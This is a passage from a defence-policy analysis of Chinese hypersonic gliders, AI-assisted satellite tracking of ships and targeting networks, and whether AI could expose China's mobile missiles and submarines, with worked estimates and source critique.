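A glider's target is also harder to predict than a ballistic missile's. Once a ballistic missile's engines have stopped, gravity largely determines its path, and a computer can calculate within minutes where it will land. A glider can turn, so if one has 1,000 kilometres left to fly and might change direction by up to 20 degrees either way, its possible targets at that distance lie along an arc about 700 kilometres long. The arc could include an airfield, a port and a nuclear command centre. Officers who would stay calm about a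 missile heading for the airfield might react very differently if it could be heading for the command centre.

Path prediction could reduce this second kind of uncertainty, though it would not show whether the warhead was nuclear or conventional. A forecast accurate to 8 kilometres would often be enough to tell the airfield from the command centre, so research like that at the Early Warning Academy could make a misunderstanding less likely if both sides had it. However, a vehicle that chose its own evasive manoeuvres would be harder to predict.

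Acton (2020), in *Is It a Nuke?*, argues that misjudging missiles before launch may be more dangerous than misjudging them in flight, because a government has days or weeks to act on the first mistake and only minutes to act on the second. He also notes that only the United States and Russia could fire nuclear weapons back before incoming ones landed, though China may now be approaching that capability.

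Both kinds of error have happened. In 1962 American intelligence saw Soviet coastal defence missiles in Cuba but wrongly judged them conventional, so plans for an invasion underestimated the danger. In 1973 the United States wrongly believed that Soviet nuclear warheads were on their way to Egypt, which helped cause an American nuclear alert. In a war with China, the first kind of error might lead the United States to bomb nuclear missiles that it took for conventional ones.

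China seems to reduce the risk by putting nuclear and conventional missiles in separate brigades, according to Acton. But the brigades may operate in the same areas once they leave their bases, and the reported double role at Korla would be an exception.

### Restoring deterrence, or threatening an opponent's forces

China's case for penetrating missile defences starts from the need to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If 20 working nuclear missiles survive the attack and the enemy's defences stop 80 per cent of them, four get through. If manoeuvring cuts the interception rate to 40 per cent, 12 get through. Without manoeuvring, China would need 60 surviving missiles to get 12 through. An enemy that expects 12 nuclear explosions rather than four has less reason to attack. China's white paper of November 2025 accordingly lists missile penetration among the capabilities of its nuclear force,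 along with early warning and rapid response.

Chinese writers also see gliders as an answer to American ones. SIPRI reports that China and Russia both regard the American programme for fast, long-range conventional strikes as a means of attacking first. They fear it could destroy their weapons and command posts, and are exploring similar weapons to deter such an attack.

Critics doubt that China needs hypersonic gliders. NSI (2025), an American research company, cites the physicist Christopher Chyba's point that existing long-range and submarine-launched missiles are already very fast, so it is unclear that a glider's speed changes any strategic decision. In Payload's *A Q&A on Hypersonic Glide Vehicles*, Jaganath Sankaran of the University of Texas saw no change in American defences large enough to justify the system China tested in 2021, in which a glider flew around the world first. Those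 doubts are weaker now that the United States has begun Golden Dome, a planned missile shield meant to stop hypersonic and other weapons, because China has to plan for the defences of the 2030s.

The more serious reply is that a missile able to penetrate defences after an attack can also do so at the start of a war. Chinese experts recognise this danger in American missiles. Zhang Yan of China's National Defense University, whose work the Jamestown Foundation summarises, has written that precise conventional weapons could threaten an adversary's nuclear forces. The same reasoning applies to China's DF-27 if it is aimed at a radar in Alaska.

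The Straits Times' *China develops missile to target planes thousands of kilometres away*, a Bloomberg report from August 2026, cites one unnamed source as saying that China has developed gliders that release air-to-air missiles against distant aircraft. The possible targets include the E-4B, a flying command post from which American leaders could direct a nuclear war. If the source is right, a conventional Chinese weapon could attack part of the American nuclear command system, and the Americans might mistake its launch for a nuclear attack. American submarines at sea could still retaliate, so the threat is mainly to warning and command.

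The Chinese argument fits a nuclear glider best, but the gliders China is known to have in service are conventional. The DF-17 cannot reach the United States, and a conventional DF-27 cannot deliver nuclear retaliation. For now, these missiles do more to threaten American bases, ships and command posts than to guarantee a second strike. This would change if China fielded the nuclear glider that the Pentagon thinks it is probably developing.

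Acton proposed in 2020 that the United States, China and Russia agree not to acquire intercontinental missiles, including gliders, whose warheads an opponent could not identify. He also suggested that each country declare which of its missiles are nuclear, conventional or both. The DF-27 has made the first proposal harder to carry out. The second would still be useful, because radar cannot determine whether a DF-27 carries a nuclear warhead, and a credible statement that the missile is only conventional would remove that doubt.

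## Satellite images and battlefield awareness

A missile like the DF-26 can hit a ship at sea only if someone finds the ship and keeps track of it until the missile arrives. China increasingly uses satellites to do this. The Star's *US weighs offensive space tactics as China satellite rivalry intensifies* (2026) quotes Kari Bingen, a former Pentagon intelligence official, as saying that the PLA now operates more than 500 intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance satellites. These satellites produce far more images than analysts can examine, so Chinese engineers want software to do much of this work.

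### From the satellite to the commander

An optical satellite carries a camera, which normally needs daylight and a clear sky. A radar satellite sends out radio pulses and records the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. Most imaging radars use a synthetic aperture, meaning they combine echoes from many points along the satellite's path to get the sharpness of a much larger antenna. Radar images are harder to read than photographs because they show how strongly each surface reflects radio waves.

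An image of a warship goes through six steps before anyone can use it.

| Step | What happens | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A satellite passes over and records the scene | Little, because orbits and weather decide what it can see |
| Processing | A computer turns raw data into a picture | Some of the work moves from the ground to the satellite |
| Detection | Someone or something notices a ship | Software searches in seconds what might take an analyst hours |
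| Identification | The ship turns out to be a carrier, a destroyer or a tanker | Faster, but unreliable if the ship covers few pixels |
| Tracking | New sightings are matched to the same ship | Software follows it in video and predicts where it will be next |
| Delivery | Its position reaches a commander or a weapon | A short message replaces a large image |

Processing on the satellite saves time because radio links are slow. A camera that records 200 colour frames a second at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels produces about 10 gigabits of data a second before compression, while a ship's coordinates and a small picture of the ship fit into a few hundred kilobits. But analysts cannot recheck images that the satellite has thrown away, so they will not find a ship in them that the software missed.

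Identification depends on training data. Stephen Chen's *China makes 'world's largest satellite image database' to train AI better* describes a Chinese Academy of Sciences collection of 15,000 images with a million labels. The labels are detailed enough to train a program to identify an aircraft's model.

### Jilin-1 and its 95 per cent

Jilin-1 is a group of more than 100 commercial satellites. The company that runs it was founded by a provincial government, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and private investors. Huang and Chiu, two Taiwanese air force officers, write in *The Impact of China's Satellite Development on Our Ground-Based Air Defence Units* that some of the satellites can film a single target for up to 120 seconds.

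In March 2022 Lin Cunbao and colleagues at the PLA's Space Engineering University published a program for tracking small moving objects in satellite video. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI turns commercial satellite into a spy tracker* reported that it located planes and cars with 95 per cent precision. Older programs managed about 14 per cent, according to Asia Times, because they treated losing sight of a target as an error. Lin's program estimates where the target was heading and searches there, so it can resume tracking a car that leaves a tunnel.

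The task is hard because the targets are tiny. At Jilin-1's resolution of about one metre, a car covers roughly eight pixels, and each frame shows more than 10 square kilometres of ground with many similar cars. *Detecting and Tracking Small and Dense Moving Objects in Satellite Videos* (2021) introduced a public test set of 47 Jilin-1 videos and found that most of the labelled objects were smaller than 50 pixels.

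In tracking research, precision usually means the share of video frames in which the program's estimate of the target's centre falls within a set distance of the true centre. *Hard Occlusions in Visual Object Tracking* (2020), a study of ordinary video, sets that distance at 20 pixels, while *Geometric-Topological Perception and Motion Prior for Real-Time Satellite Video Object Tracking* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sets it at five. If each pixel covers one metre, a program could follow the wrong car 15 metres behind the right one and score perfectly under the 20-pixel limit.

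The score also leaves out most of what a commander needs to know. Such tests normally begin with the target already marked, so they do not measure whether the program could have found it. They also do not measure whether it can tell an army truck from a delivery van. An average does not show how the failures are spread. A program could score 95 per cent by following 19 cars perfectly and losing the twentieth at once, or by briefly losing every car and finding it again.

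For a program that searches images, precision instead means the share of its detections that are correct. If it reports 20 missile launchers and 19 are real, its precision is 95 per cent. But if the images contained 100 launchers, it missed 81. Under either definition, then, Lin's figure does not mean that the satellite finds 95 per cent of small objects.

Saalman writes in her 2026 study that China "equipped" Jilin-1 with this AI in April 2022, but the newspaper reported only that engineers could upload the program to some satellites already in orbit. The evidence shows a published test on real video, not a fielded system.

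### When did a satellite find the USS Harry S. Truman?

Saalman also describes a Chinese AI-powered satellite tracking the American aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. Chen's *Chinese smart satellite tracks US aircraft carrier in real time, researchers say* dates this to 17 June 2021, when the ship was heading to an exercise off Long Island, New York. Saalman mistakenly dates it to May 2022. EurAsian Times' *Tracking America* reproduces a US Navy photograph of the Truman in the Atlantic dated 17 June 2021. The engineers published their paper in April 2022, and Chen reported on it in May.

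Saalman's footnote cites an Asia Times article about Jilin-1 from 11 April 2022, which is too early to have described an event in May. She cites the same article for radar images that appeared in 2024. She probably meant a later Asia Times article that covers both subjects and dates the newspaper report to May 2022.

The engineers work for DFH Satellite, a Beijing satellite manufacturer. They wrote that their software analysed more than 200 frames a second on board the satellite, recognised the carrier and sent its exact coordinates to Beijing. In the past, analysts on the ground usually had results only after such an exercise was over. According to International Business Times' *China's New AI-Powered Satellite Can Send Real Time Targeting Info*, the software discards useless data before transmission and also located military assets in Australia.

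The Navy's photograph confirms that the ship was at sea that day, but it does not show whether the satellite recognised it or how quickly the alert arrived. The engineers did not name the satellite, and they published ten months later, when anyone could look up where the carrier had been. Even if their account is accurate, it describes one detection of a very large ship near its home coast in peacetime. In a war, a carrier would try much harder to hide, and a missile crew would need repeated updates on its position.

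### Radar images of Norfolk

In April 2024 a Chinese company released radar images of Naval Station Norfolk in Virginia, the world's largest naval base. Day's *Carriers from space (part 2)* notes that they show three aircraft carriers. Asia Times also counted two destroyers and four unidentified ships. EurAsian Times' *China Scans 'World's Largest Naval Base' In USA* reports that after the images spread on the Chinese social network Weibo, defence analysts traced them to the Taijing-4 03 satellite.

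The evidence of AI is better for this satellite than for most Chinese weapons. *Design and in-orbit application of Ku-band high resolution intelligent SAR satellite system* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a paper by its developers, lists "intelligent" on-board image processing and improved target detection and recognition among the satellite's features. Saalman adds that the satellite is thought to belong to a group of five radar satellites with AI processors.

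The Norfolk images show that analysts can use a small commercial radar satellite to count carriers in port in any weather. This has some military value because it reveals when a carrier has left its berth. The images themselves are not evidence that the AI works, since the base's location is well known, its ships were tied up, and people identified them.

### A language model that runs the analysis

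The programs described so far each do one job. In spring 2026, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Aerospace Information Research Institute described the Air Target Agent System, which uses a language model to combine many such programs. Their paper appeared in the journal of the PLA's Space Engineering University.

The Star's *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance* describes how the system handles a request to analyze a port. Its language model splits the request into finding ships, classifying them, examining the docks and predicting traffic. It then chooses a program for each task, runs several at the same time and lets them share results. In one test, a recognition program failed because other software was already using the graphics chips it needed. The system diagnosed the problem and switched to another program without human help.

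The researchers report that the time for a port analysis fell from 342 to 198 seconds and the share of tasks completed successfully rose from 70 to 90 per cent. The reliability of the second result depends on how many tasks they tried. If each system was tested on 20 tasks, two equally good systems would produce a gap that large in favour of the new one about one time in 12. Switching programs also carries a risk because the replacement may have different weaknesses, so an officer who receives the final report should know which program produced it.

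Despite the headline, the published test concerned a port, and the system planned how to analyse images. It did not steer satellites or choose targets for weapons. It saved 144 seconds, which is useful but modest. A ship at 30 knots (56 kilometres an hour) travels about 2.2 kilometres in that time, and the wait for the next satellite can be far longer.

### Combining data from many sensors

No single sensor gives a commander everything. A photograph may show what kind of ship it is, a radar can find it under cloud, and a radio receiver may pick up its transmissions. Sensor fusion combines such data into one estimate. Suppose a radar satellite places a ship with a typical error of 400 metres and an optical satellite with an error of 300 metres. If the errors are independent, the best estimate gives each position a weight of one divided by the square of its error. The combined error is

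1 ÷ √(1/400² + 1/300²) = 240 metres

This works only if both satellites saw the same ship at the same time. If they saw two ships 20 kilometres apart, the formula places one ship in the empty water between them and still gives its error as 240 metres. Deciding which sightings show the same ship is therefore harder than averaging them. It is a natural job for AI, but a wrong match can make a wrong position look unusually certain.

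The PLA has been buying such software for years. In 2020 the Strategic Support Force and institutes of China's main space company ordered systems for analysing images and merging data from several sources, to be built into satellites. The requests from 2023 and 2024 go further. Probasco and colleagues sort them into three levels of difficulty:

- improving a weak or damaged signal from one sensor
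- combining several sensors to locate and identify an object
- merging very different data, including images from foreign-owned satellites, to understand what military equipment or even a drone swarm is doing

Many requests were for ways to learn the normal pattern of shipping from the position signals that civilian vessels broadcast, so that ships departing from it stand out. Others were for software to detect camouflaged objects, help missiles distinguish targets from their background, or assess damage after a strike.

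Researchers are also trying to follow targets from one satellite to the next. *Airport Aircraft Target Tracking Method Based on Joint Surveillance* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses Jilin-1 images for a method of tracking aircraft at airports with several low-orbit satellites. All six authors work at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences.

### Kill chains, webs and meshes

A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. American doctrine divides it into six steps: finding the target, fixing its position and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon and the time to use it, striking, and assessing the result. Most of the PLA's targeting requests concern the first three steps.

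A chain fails if any step fails, so if each of the six steps works 90 per cent of the time, the whole chain works only 53 per cent of the time. A kill web offers several routes to the same result, so another satellite or aircraft can take over when one is lost. With two fully independent chains, the chance that at least one works rises to 78 per cent. A kill mesh has so many possible routes that algorithms have to choose among them.

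These definitions of webs and meshes come from a study of Chinese work on the subject, published in July 2026 by CNA, an American defence research organisation. CNA found intense research by people connected to China's military and national security institutions, and concluded that the subject appears to be a priority for the PLA. It also warned that a mesh is harder to break than a chain but may be less predictable. That could be a problem for the side using it too, because a commander may approve a strike without knowing which sensors identified the target, and so without knowing whether they share a weakness.

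Reports describe rehearsals and combat use as well as research. Bingen says the PLA has been using satellites linked to its battle networks to rehearse, in the Gobi Desert, attacks on American ports, ships and airfields. EurAsian Times' *Chinese "Kill Web" Is Giving Sleepless Nights To American Generals* cites a Chinese industry magazine's account of how Pakistan's air force fought India with Chinese equipment. In that account, one platform locked on to the target, another launched the missile and a third guided it. The magazine belongs to the industry that sells such equipment, and its account does not establish that AI was involved.

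A moving carrier remains a much harder target than an airfield. Asia Times cites a 2024 study by Nouwens and co-authors, which concluded that China can readily threaten fixed targets but would find carrier groups far more difficult. It also cites a 2025 study by Jonathan Caverley, who argued that a long-range strike on a carrier needs unbroken links between sensors, communications and weapons, and that many of these links run through vulnerable satellites. A web would help with broken links, but a sensor would still have to find the carrier.

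### Gaps, clouds, decoys and unfamiliar scenes

A satellite in low orbit soon passes out of sight of any one place. eoPortal, a reference website on space missions, calculates that three Jilin-1 satellites of one type pass over a place on the equator about once a day. The planned full constellation of 138 satellites would pass over any place 15 to 17 times a day, or about every 90 minutes on average, according to Smid's *An analysis of Chinese remote sensing satellites*. In 90 minutes a ship at 30 knots can travel 83 kilometres in any direction, so the search area grows to about 22,000 square kilometres. A Jilin-1 video frame of 10 square kilometres covers less than a two-thousandth of that area.

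The passes are not evenly spaced either. Under the plan for one Jilin-1 series, the satellites cross between about 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. local time, when the light is good. A ship that sailed just after the day's last pass could be 1,100 kilometres away by the time the series photographed the area again the next morning. AI can predict the ship's most likely route, but a captain who knows when the satellites pass can avoid that route.

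Cloud makes the gaps longer. If it hid a ship on half of all passes at random, four passes in a row would fail one time in 16. The true figure is higher because a storm can cover the same water for days. Wen and colleagues try to use a target's past motion to track it through short interruptions in a video, since vehicles seen from above usually move smoothly. This works for a car passing under a bridge, but not for a ship that changes course during a night under cloud.

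Radar satellites are the main solution to both problems. Chen's *3 satellites to track all?* reports that in 2026 China released images from a radar satellite 35,800 kilometres up that had followed a Japanese tanker in the South China Sea. At that height a satellite stays over the same region, so it can watch continuously. The article suggests that three such satellites could watch important targets around the world at all hours. The tanker was 340 metres long, about the size of a carrier, so the result weakens the argument that carriers can rely on gaps between satellite passes to avoid being tracked. However, it does not show that the radar could distinguish a carrier from other large ships.

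Decoys also make identification harder. A barge carrying metal reflectors can return a strong radar echo, and a painted or inflatable model may fool a camera. Combining sensors makes deception more difficult, because a decoy must then resemble the real target on all of them. But software learns from examples, and few of those will show decoys that an enemy has kept secret for a war. Probasco and colleagues recommend that the United States respond to China's improving surveillance by investing in deception, among other measures.

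Programs also do worse on scenes unlike those they were trained on. Wen and colleagues found that leading trackers built for ordinary video lost much of their accuracy on satellite video, where targets have little texture and may appear at any angle. Accuracy could fall similarly when a program trained on images of calm harbours is used on rough seas, or when one trained on peacetime images is used on ships that have changed their formations and covered their decks. The PLA can collect many images of American ships in peacetime, but very few of those ships at war with China.

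### Seeing forces and misreading intentions

Good images can calm a crisis, which is the benefit Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng expected from better reconnaissance. If Chinese leaders hear a rumour of an imminent attack but can see that American bombers are still parked and carriers are in port, they have a reason to wait.

Events in 2026 showed a limit to this argument. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence 'exposing' U.S. forces* (2026) describes MizarVision, a Hangzhou company that uses AI to analyse satellite images and the signals that ships and aircraft broadcast. Before the war with Iran, images attributed to the company showed two American carrier groups on their way and the types of aircraft gathering at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The company also claims to have tracked the American build-up months before the capture of Venezuela's president,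 Nicolás Maduro. Yet analysts told the newspaper that the operation to capture him caught Beijing off guard.

Analysts treat this as a sign that the companies exaggerate. Another explanation is that the companies detected the ships correctly, but nobody could tell what the ships were for. A build-up looks much the same whether a government is planning an attack, an exercise or a bluff, so more images may make a fearful government more afraid. Private companies add to the confusion because an opponent cannot easily tell whether the companies' posts reflect what the Chinese government knows or wants.

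This technology matters less for nuclear retaliation than for conventional strikes, because cities and large bases do not move and China could target them with old maps. AI helps most against ships and other moving targets, which conventional missiles would attack in a regional war. It could protect China's deterrent indirectly by keeping American carriers at a distance, but its main effect is to make those carriers easier to hit. If the United States used the same methods, it would threaten China's mobile launchers.

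Mistakes are a danger partly because sightings go out of date quickly. A ship travelling at 30 knots can be 10 kilometres from where it was seen in 11 minutes. A commander who waits for a second satellite to confirm the target may lose it, and so has a reason to fire on the first report. Faster analysis could give the commander time to check, or the PLA could simply come to expect faster decisions. If the missile is a DF-26, an error could be worse than a wasted shot, because the Americans could not tell whether the warhead was nuclear.

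China's dependence on satellites also makes those satellites tempting targets at the start of a war. An attack meant to protect carriers might look to Beijing like preparation for a larger attack, especially if it also affected the infrared satellites that detect missile launches. The American and Chinese governments have few ways to clear up such a misunderstanding. Bingen says when an American satellite is on course to hit a Chinese one, the Americans send an email without knowing whether anyone will answer.

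## The fear that AI will expose China's missiles and submarines

The kind of software that helps Chinese satellites track foreign ships could also help the United States track China's missile trucks and submarines. Chinese strategists have written about this danger for years, and some foreign analysts think it is one reason for China's nuclear build-up.

### How better reconnaissance could weaken deterrence

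Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University set out the danger in their 2018 report, and other Chinese writers have since added to it. The full argument has five steps:

1. Under its no-first-use pledge, China can deter a nuclear attack only with weapons that would survive one.
2. An enemy can map silos in peacetime. The weapons most likely to survive are those it cannot find, on trucks and submarines.
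3. AI could find them by searching satellite images, radar data and underwater sound faster than human analysts can.
4. Accurate conventional weapons could then destroy them, so the attacker would not have to start a nuclear war.
5. Even if no attack comes, deterrence suffers once either side doubts that enough Chinese weapons would survive.

The arms control specialist Li Bin writes in Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* that the United States is already working on the third step. He says it has improved its ability to detect Chinese submarines in the South China Sea and the Pacific, and is trying to develop satellites that can monitor mobile missiles.

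Cai Cuihong of Fudan University developed the fourth and fifth steps in a chapter of the 2019 SIPRI volume that Saalman edited. Governments are more willing to threaten a conventional attack than a nuclear one, so a conventional threat to nuclear forces puts more pressure on an opponent. The opponent might give in, use its nuclear weapons before it lost them, fire what was left after a partly successful attack, or launch by accident in the confusion. Cai thinks China and Russia have more to fear than the United States because they rely mainly on mobile land-based missiles.

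Cai also describes a "psychological anxiety effect", in which governments that fear falling behind in AI pursue an advantage over their rivals instead of a stable balance. But Cai acknowledges that automatic target recognition remains extremely difficult, and that better tracking could also reassure both sides.

It is less clear how far China's leaders share these fears. Cai, a Chinese scholar, relies on an American report for the claim that China and Russia seem to think the United States is using AI to threaten their nuclear forces. That report, by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND (2018), was based on three workshops held in 2017. Cai also takes from it the forecast that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by 2040, calling this "likely" in one passage and saying it "may" happen in another.

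Other Chinese authors also draw on Western work. Su and Yuan (2023), in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, cite two PLA analysts who followed the security scholar James Johnson's article *Artificial Intelligence: A Threat to Strategic Stability*, which argues that AI-enhanced conventional weapons could compromise nuclear forces. Chinese and Western experts who agree on this point have often read the same work.

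### Following a missile truck

China keeps its mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime. As the blogger pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a surprise attack would catch them there, and the attacker would hardly need AI to find them. Tracking becomes important in a crisis, when the launchers drive out to their hiding places.

The attacker would then have to notice each departure, distinguish launchers from other heavy trucks, and follow them at night and under cloud. Tunnels make this harder, since a truck can go in at one entrance and come out at another. Liu's *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back* quotes Wang Xiangsui, a former PLA colonel, as saying that China has built an "underground Great Wall" of tunnels to hide and move its missiles.

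Suppose, with invented numbers, that a launcher can drive in any direction at 30 kilometres an hour. After t hours without a sighting, it could be anywhere in a circle with an area of

π × (30t)² square kilometres

so doubling the delay quadruples the area. The last column below assumes that a nuclear warhead destroys any truck within 3 kilometres.

| Time since last sighting | Area to search | Nuclear warheads needed to cover it |
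|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 79 km² | 3 |
| 1 hour | 2,800 km² | 100 |
| 3 hours | 25,000 km² | 900 |
| 6 hours | 100,000 km² | 3,600 |

Conventional warheads could not cover such areas. If each warhead destroyed trucks within 100 metres, the attacker would need 2,500 of them for the ten-minute circle alone. A conventional attack therefore requires the truck's current position and a way to correct the weapon's aim in flight, because the truck can move 10 kilometres during a 20-minute missile flight. This makes the fourth step of the Chinese argument harder than the third.

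The table overstates the difficulty of the attacker's search in one respect, because heavy launchers need strong roads. If the area contains one kilometre of suitable road for every 10 square kilometres, the attacker has to search only about 280 kilometres of road after an hour. Software could also identify the routes launchers usually take and the places they usually stop, and launchers are much easier targets when stopped.

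But the software would also have to distinguish launchers from ordinary trucks. Suppose the search area contains 20 launchers and 20,000 other heavy trucks, and a program recognises 95 per cent of the launchers but mistakes 1 per cent of the other trucks for launchers. It would mark 19 launchers and 200 ordinary trucks. More than nine in ten of the vehicles it marked would not be launchers, and decoys would make this worse.

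The attacker must also destroy nearly every launcher at the same time. If China has 100 trucks on the move and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, five survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 is about 0.6 per cent. At 99 per cent per truck, the chance of destroying all 100 is still only 37 per cent. These figures assume each attack succeeds or fails independently. A single problem for the attacker, such as an unfamiliar type of camouflage, could save many trucks at once.

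On a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Nikita Lalwani asked whether an American president would believe an AI system's output if it gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Nobody could fully test that output without attacking. A president who doubted it would have a strong reason not to attack, so uncertainty can also protect China.

Chinese leaders, too, may be uncertain about how good the American software is and how much the president trusts it. They may prepare for the worst or, as the retired US Air Force general Shanahan (2025) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, see more reason to strike first.

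### Drones, silos and recent attacks

Some Chinese writers expect drones to help hunt China's missile launchers. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 review of Chinese writing, cites an opinion piece in the PLA's official newspaper. The piece warned that drone swarms could get through several layers of air defence and attack launchers, command systems and warning radars before China could retaliate. The result would be "unilaterally assured destruction", a play on the cold-war term "mutually assured destruction".

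The same review cites a 2020 article in a Peking University journal that rejects this fear. Drones with conventional explosives can do little to a reinforced silo, and they have a much shorter range than ballistic missiles. Mountains, caves and distance also protect mobile launchers. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, writing in that journal the same year, concluded that AI would strengthen the conventional deterrence of large states without affecting the stability that rests on nuclear deterrence.

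Two campaigns in 2025 gave the pessimists new evidence. Israel greatly reduced Iran's ability to fire ballistic missiles in retaliation, and Ukraine attacked Russian strategic bombers at their bases. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* concludes that China's forces are more vulnerable to a disarming attack than the number of its warheads suggests. However, the Russian bombers were parked in the open, and Israeli aircraft could operate over much of Iran, which would be far harder for American aircraft to do over inland China.

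In a paper for SIPRI, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer (2025) expect the main retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states to remain survivable in the near term. They expect large and varied arsenals to stay fairly secure, but say smaller ones may become more vulnerable. China's force has been growing from a small arsenal towards a large and varied one.

### Listening for submarines

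Light and most radio waves fade quickly in seawater, but sound can travel a long way, so navies search for submarines mainly by listening. Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick up the noise of a submarine's pumps, engines and propeller. Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for an echo, but the pulse also reveals the searcher. Aircraft can carry instruments that sense how a steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but these work only at short range. Researchers have also tried to detect the faint wake that a submerged submarine may leave on the surface.

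Passive sonar detects a submarine if the sound that arrives stands out enough from the background. Engineers measure each quantity in decibels, a logarithmic scale, and the largest loss of sound they can tolerate on the way is

loss = submarine's noise − background noise + gain from the microphones − detection threshold

Suppose the submarine makes 120 decibels of noise, the background is 65, an array of microphones adds 15, and the operator needs a margin of 10. The sound can then lose 60 decibels and still be detected. If it spreads evenly in all directions, the loss is 20 times the logarithm of the distance in metres, so the submarine can be detected up to one kilometre away.

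Machine learning could lower the detection threshold. A program trained on many recordings can learn to distinguish the steady tones of a submarine's machinery from the sounds of whales, rain and merchant ships. If it can recognise a submarine from a signal 6 decibels weaker, the detection range doubles from one kilometre to two, and the area under watch grows fourfold. Making the submarine 6 decibels quieter would bring the range back to one kilometre.

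AI can also combine faint signals from many sensors, even when no single signal would justify an alarm. But it needs recordings to learn from, and navies have few of an enemy's quietest submarines on patrol. A large network also makes many thousands of checks for every submarine that passes, so even a low error rate can produce many false contacts.

### Will the oceans become transparent?

According to the Jamestown Foundation's review, Chinese experts disagree about uncrewed underwater vehicles. Some expect cheap vehicles to monitor the narrow passages that submarines have to use, follow any submarine they find, and keep it out of certain areas. Others say that nobody could deploy enough of them to cover the ocean. The review takes this objection from the same 2020 article it cites for scepticism about drones, so it is hard to tell how many Chinese experts share it.

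A rough calculation partly supports both sides. A vehicle that can detect a submarine by sound from two kilometres away covers about 12.6 square kilometres, so covering the 3.5 million square kilometres of the South China Sea would take roughly 280,000 vehicles. The Luzon Strait, one of the main routes from the South China Sea to the Pacific, is about 250 kilometres wide. A single line across it would need only about 63 vehicles, plus replacements for those that leave to recharge.

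Detecting a submarine in a strait is still much easier than following it. A submarine moving at 10 knots (18.5 kilometres an hour) would cross one vehicle's listening area in about 13 minutes, and a small battery-powered vehicle could not keep up for long. If no ship or aircraft took over, a day later the submarine could be anywhere in an area of about 620,000 square kilometres. Submarines could therefore become easy to detect in a few straits long before they become easy to detect throughout the oceans.

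This would hurt China more than the United States. The United States has 14 missile submarines to China's six, and they can reach deep water without passing through straits near a rival's coast. An expert at the University of International Relations in Beijing, cited in the review, says Chinese researchers study the effect of AI on submarines because China's are fewer and perform worse than those of other nuclear powers.

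China's submarines could avoid the straits if they could fire from waters near home. Liu's article gives an estimated range of more than 12,000 kilometres for the newest submarine-launched missile, the JL-3, which would let it reach the United States from the Chinese coast. Kristensen and colleagues give a lower estimate, which would still require the submarines to leave the South China Sea.

### China's undersea drones and the "Underwater Great Wall"

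China is developing its own uncrewed vehicles and sensors. In 2015 the state shipbuilding company exhibited a proposal for an "Underwater Great Wall", a network of seabed microphones, surface stations and underwater vehicles that would detect foreign submarines near China. The United States built a similar network of seabed microphones during the cold war. The proposal is unrelated to the tunnels for land-based missiles, despite its name.

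Parts of such a network exist. Chinese institutes operate underwater gliders, which move by changing their buoyancy and collect data on temperature and salinity. This data is useful to militaries because both properties bend the path of sound. The Sea-Whale 2000, a robot submarine, is a related research vehicle. China has also placed experimental sensor stations in the South China Sea, and in 2017 it approved a seabed observation network for scientific research.

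The navy's own underwater vehicles are harder to judge. It paraded one, the HSU-001, in October 2019 and showed much larger ones in September 2025. The parades show that the hulls exist, but not how well the vehicles navigate, how far their sonar reaches, or how many the navy has. No public evidence shows that China has combined these systems into a working barrier that can find and follow American submarines.

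If China completed the wall, it would help the navy keep American attack submarines away from China's missile submarines, making retaliation more assured. It would also create new ways for a conventional war to escalate. The United States would have good reason to destroy the sensors early in a war to protect its own submarines, and Beijing could take this as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. Saalman's 2019 volume raises another danger, that a government might be unable to tell an accidental collision with an uncrewed vehicle from a deliberate one.

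### Hardening, deception, and a larger force

Chen and Zhu proposed that a threatened state could harden its forces, deceive the enemy's reconnaissance or attack its sensors. Hardening and deception are safer because a deeper tunnel or a convincing decoy helps a missile survive without threatening anyone. Attacking sensors could work, especially against a system that relies on a few satellites, but the attacks would have to come early to be useful. An American government that suddenly lost satellite coverage might conclude that a Chinese attack was coming.

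China could also respond by building more weapons. Suppose it wants 20 launchers to survive an attack. If the enemy can find and destroy half of them, China needs 40. If the enemy can destroy 80 per cent, it needs 100, and at 95 per cent it needs 400. A modest improvement in American tracking, or just Beijing's belief that tracking has improved, could therefore justify a very large increase. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao warned in 2025 that American military AI could set off an arms race and invite pre-emptive nuclear strikes. They advise China both to negotiate rules and to greatly improve its own AI-enabled forces.

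Silos are easy to find on satellite images, but building many of them can still address this fear because an attacker would need more warheads to destroy them all. Aiming two warheads at each of the 350 new silos would take 700, even if many of the silos were empty. This protection depends on the attacker having to use nuclear weapons, and would be much weaker if accurate conventional missiles could destroy the silos. China could also launch the silo missiles before the attack arrived, in an early warning counterstrike.

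Fear of AI is probably a small part of the reason for the build-up. China began building the silos in 2020 and must have planned them earlier, when the AI threat was mostly discussed in academic papers. American missile defences and precision weapons had worried Chinese strategists for much longer. Chernavskikh and Palayer similarly claim only that concern about advanced American conventional weapons, which they expect to become more autonomous, is probably one factor.

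### Status, domestic politics and Taiwan

Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, reviews the competing explanations and warns that even Chinese officials may not know Xi's reasons. Fiona Cunningham and Li Bin, whose view is closest to China's own, think the aim is still to prevent nuclear coercion and be able to retaliate, but that China now needs a stronger force because American capabilities have changed.

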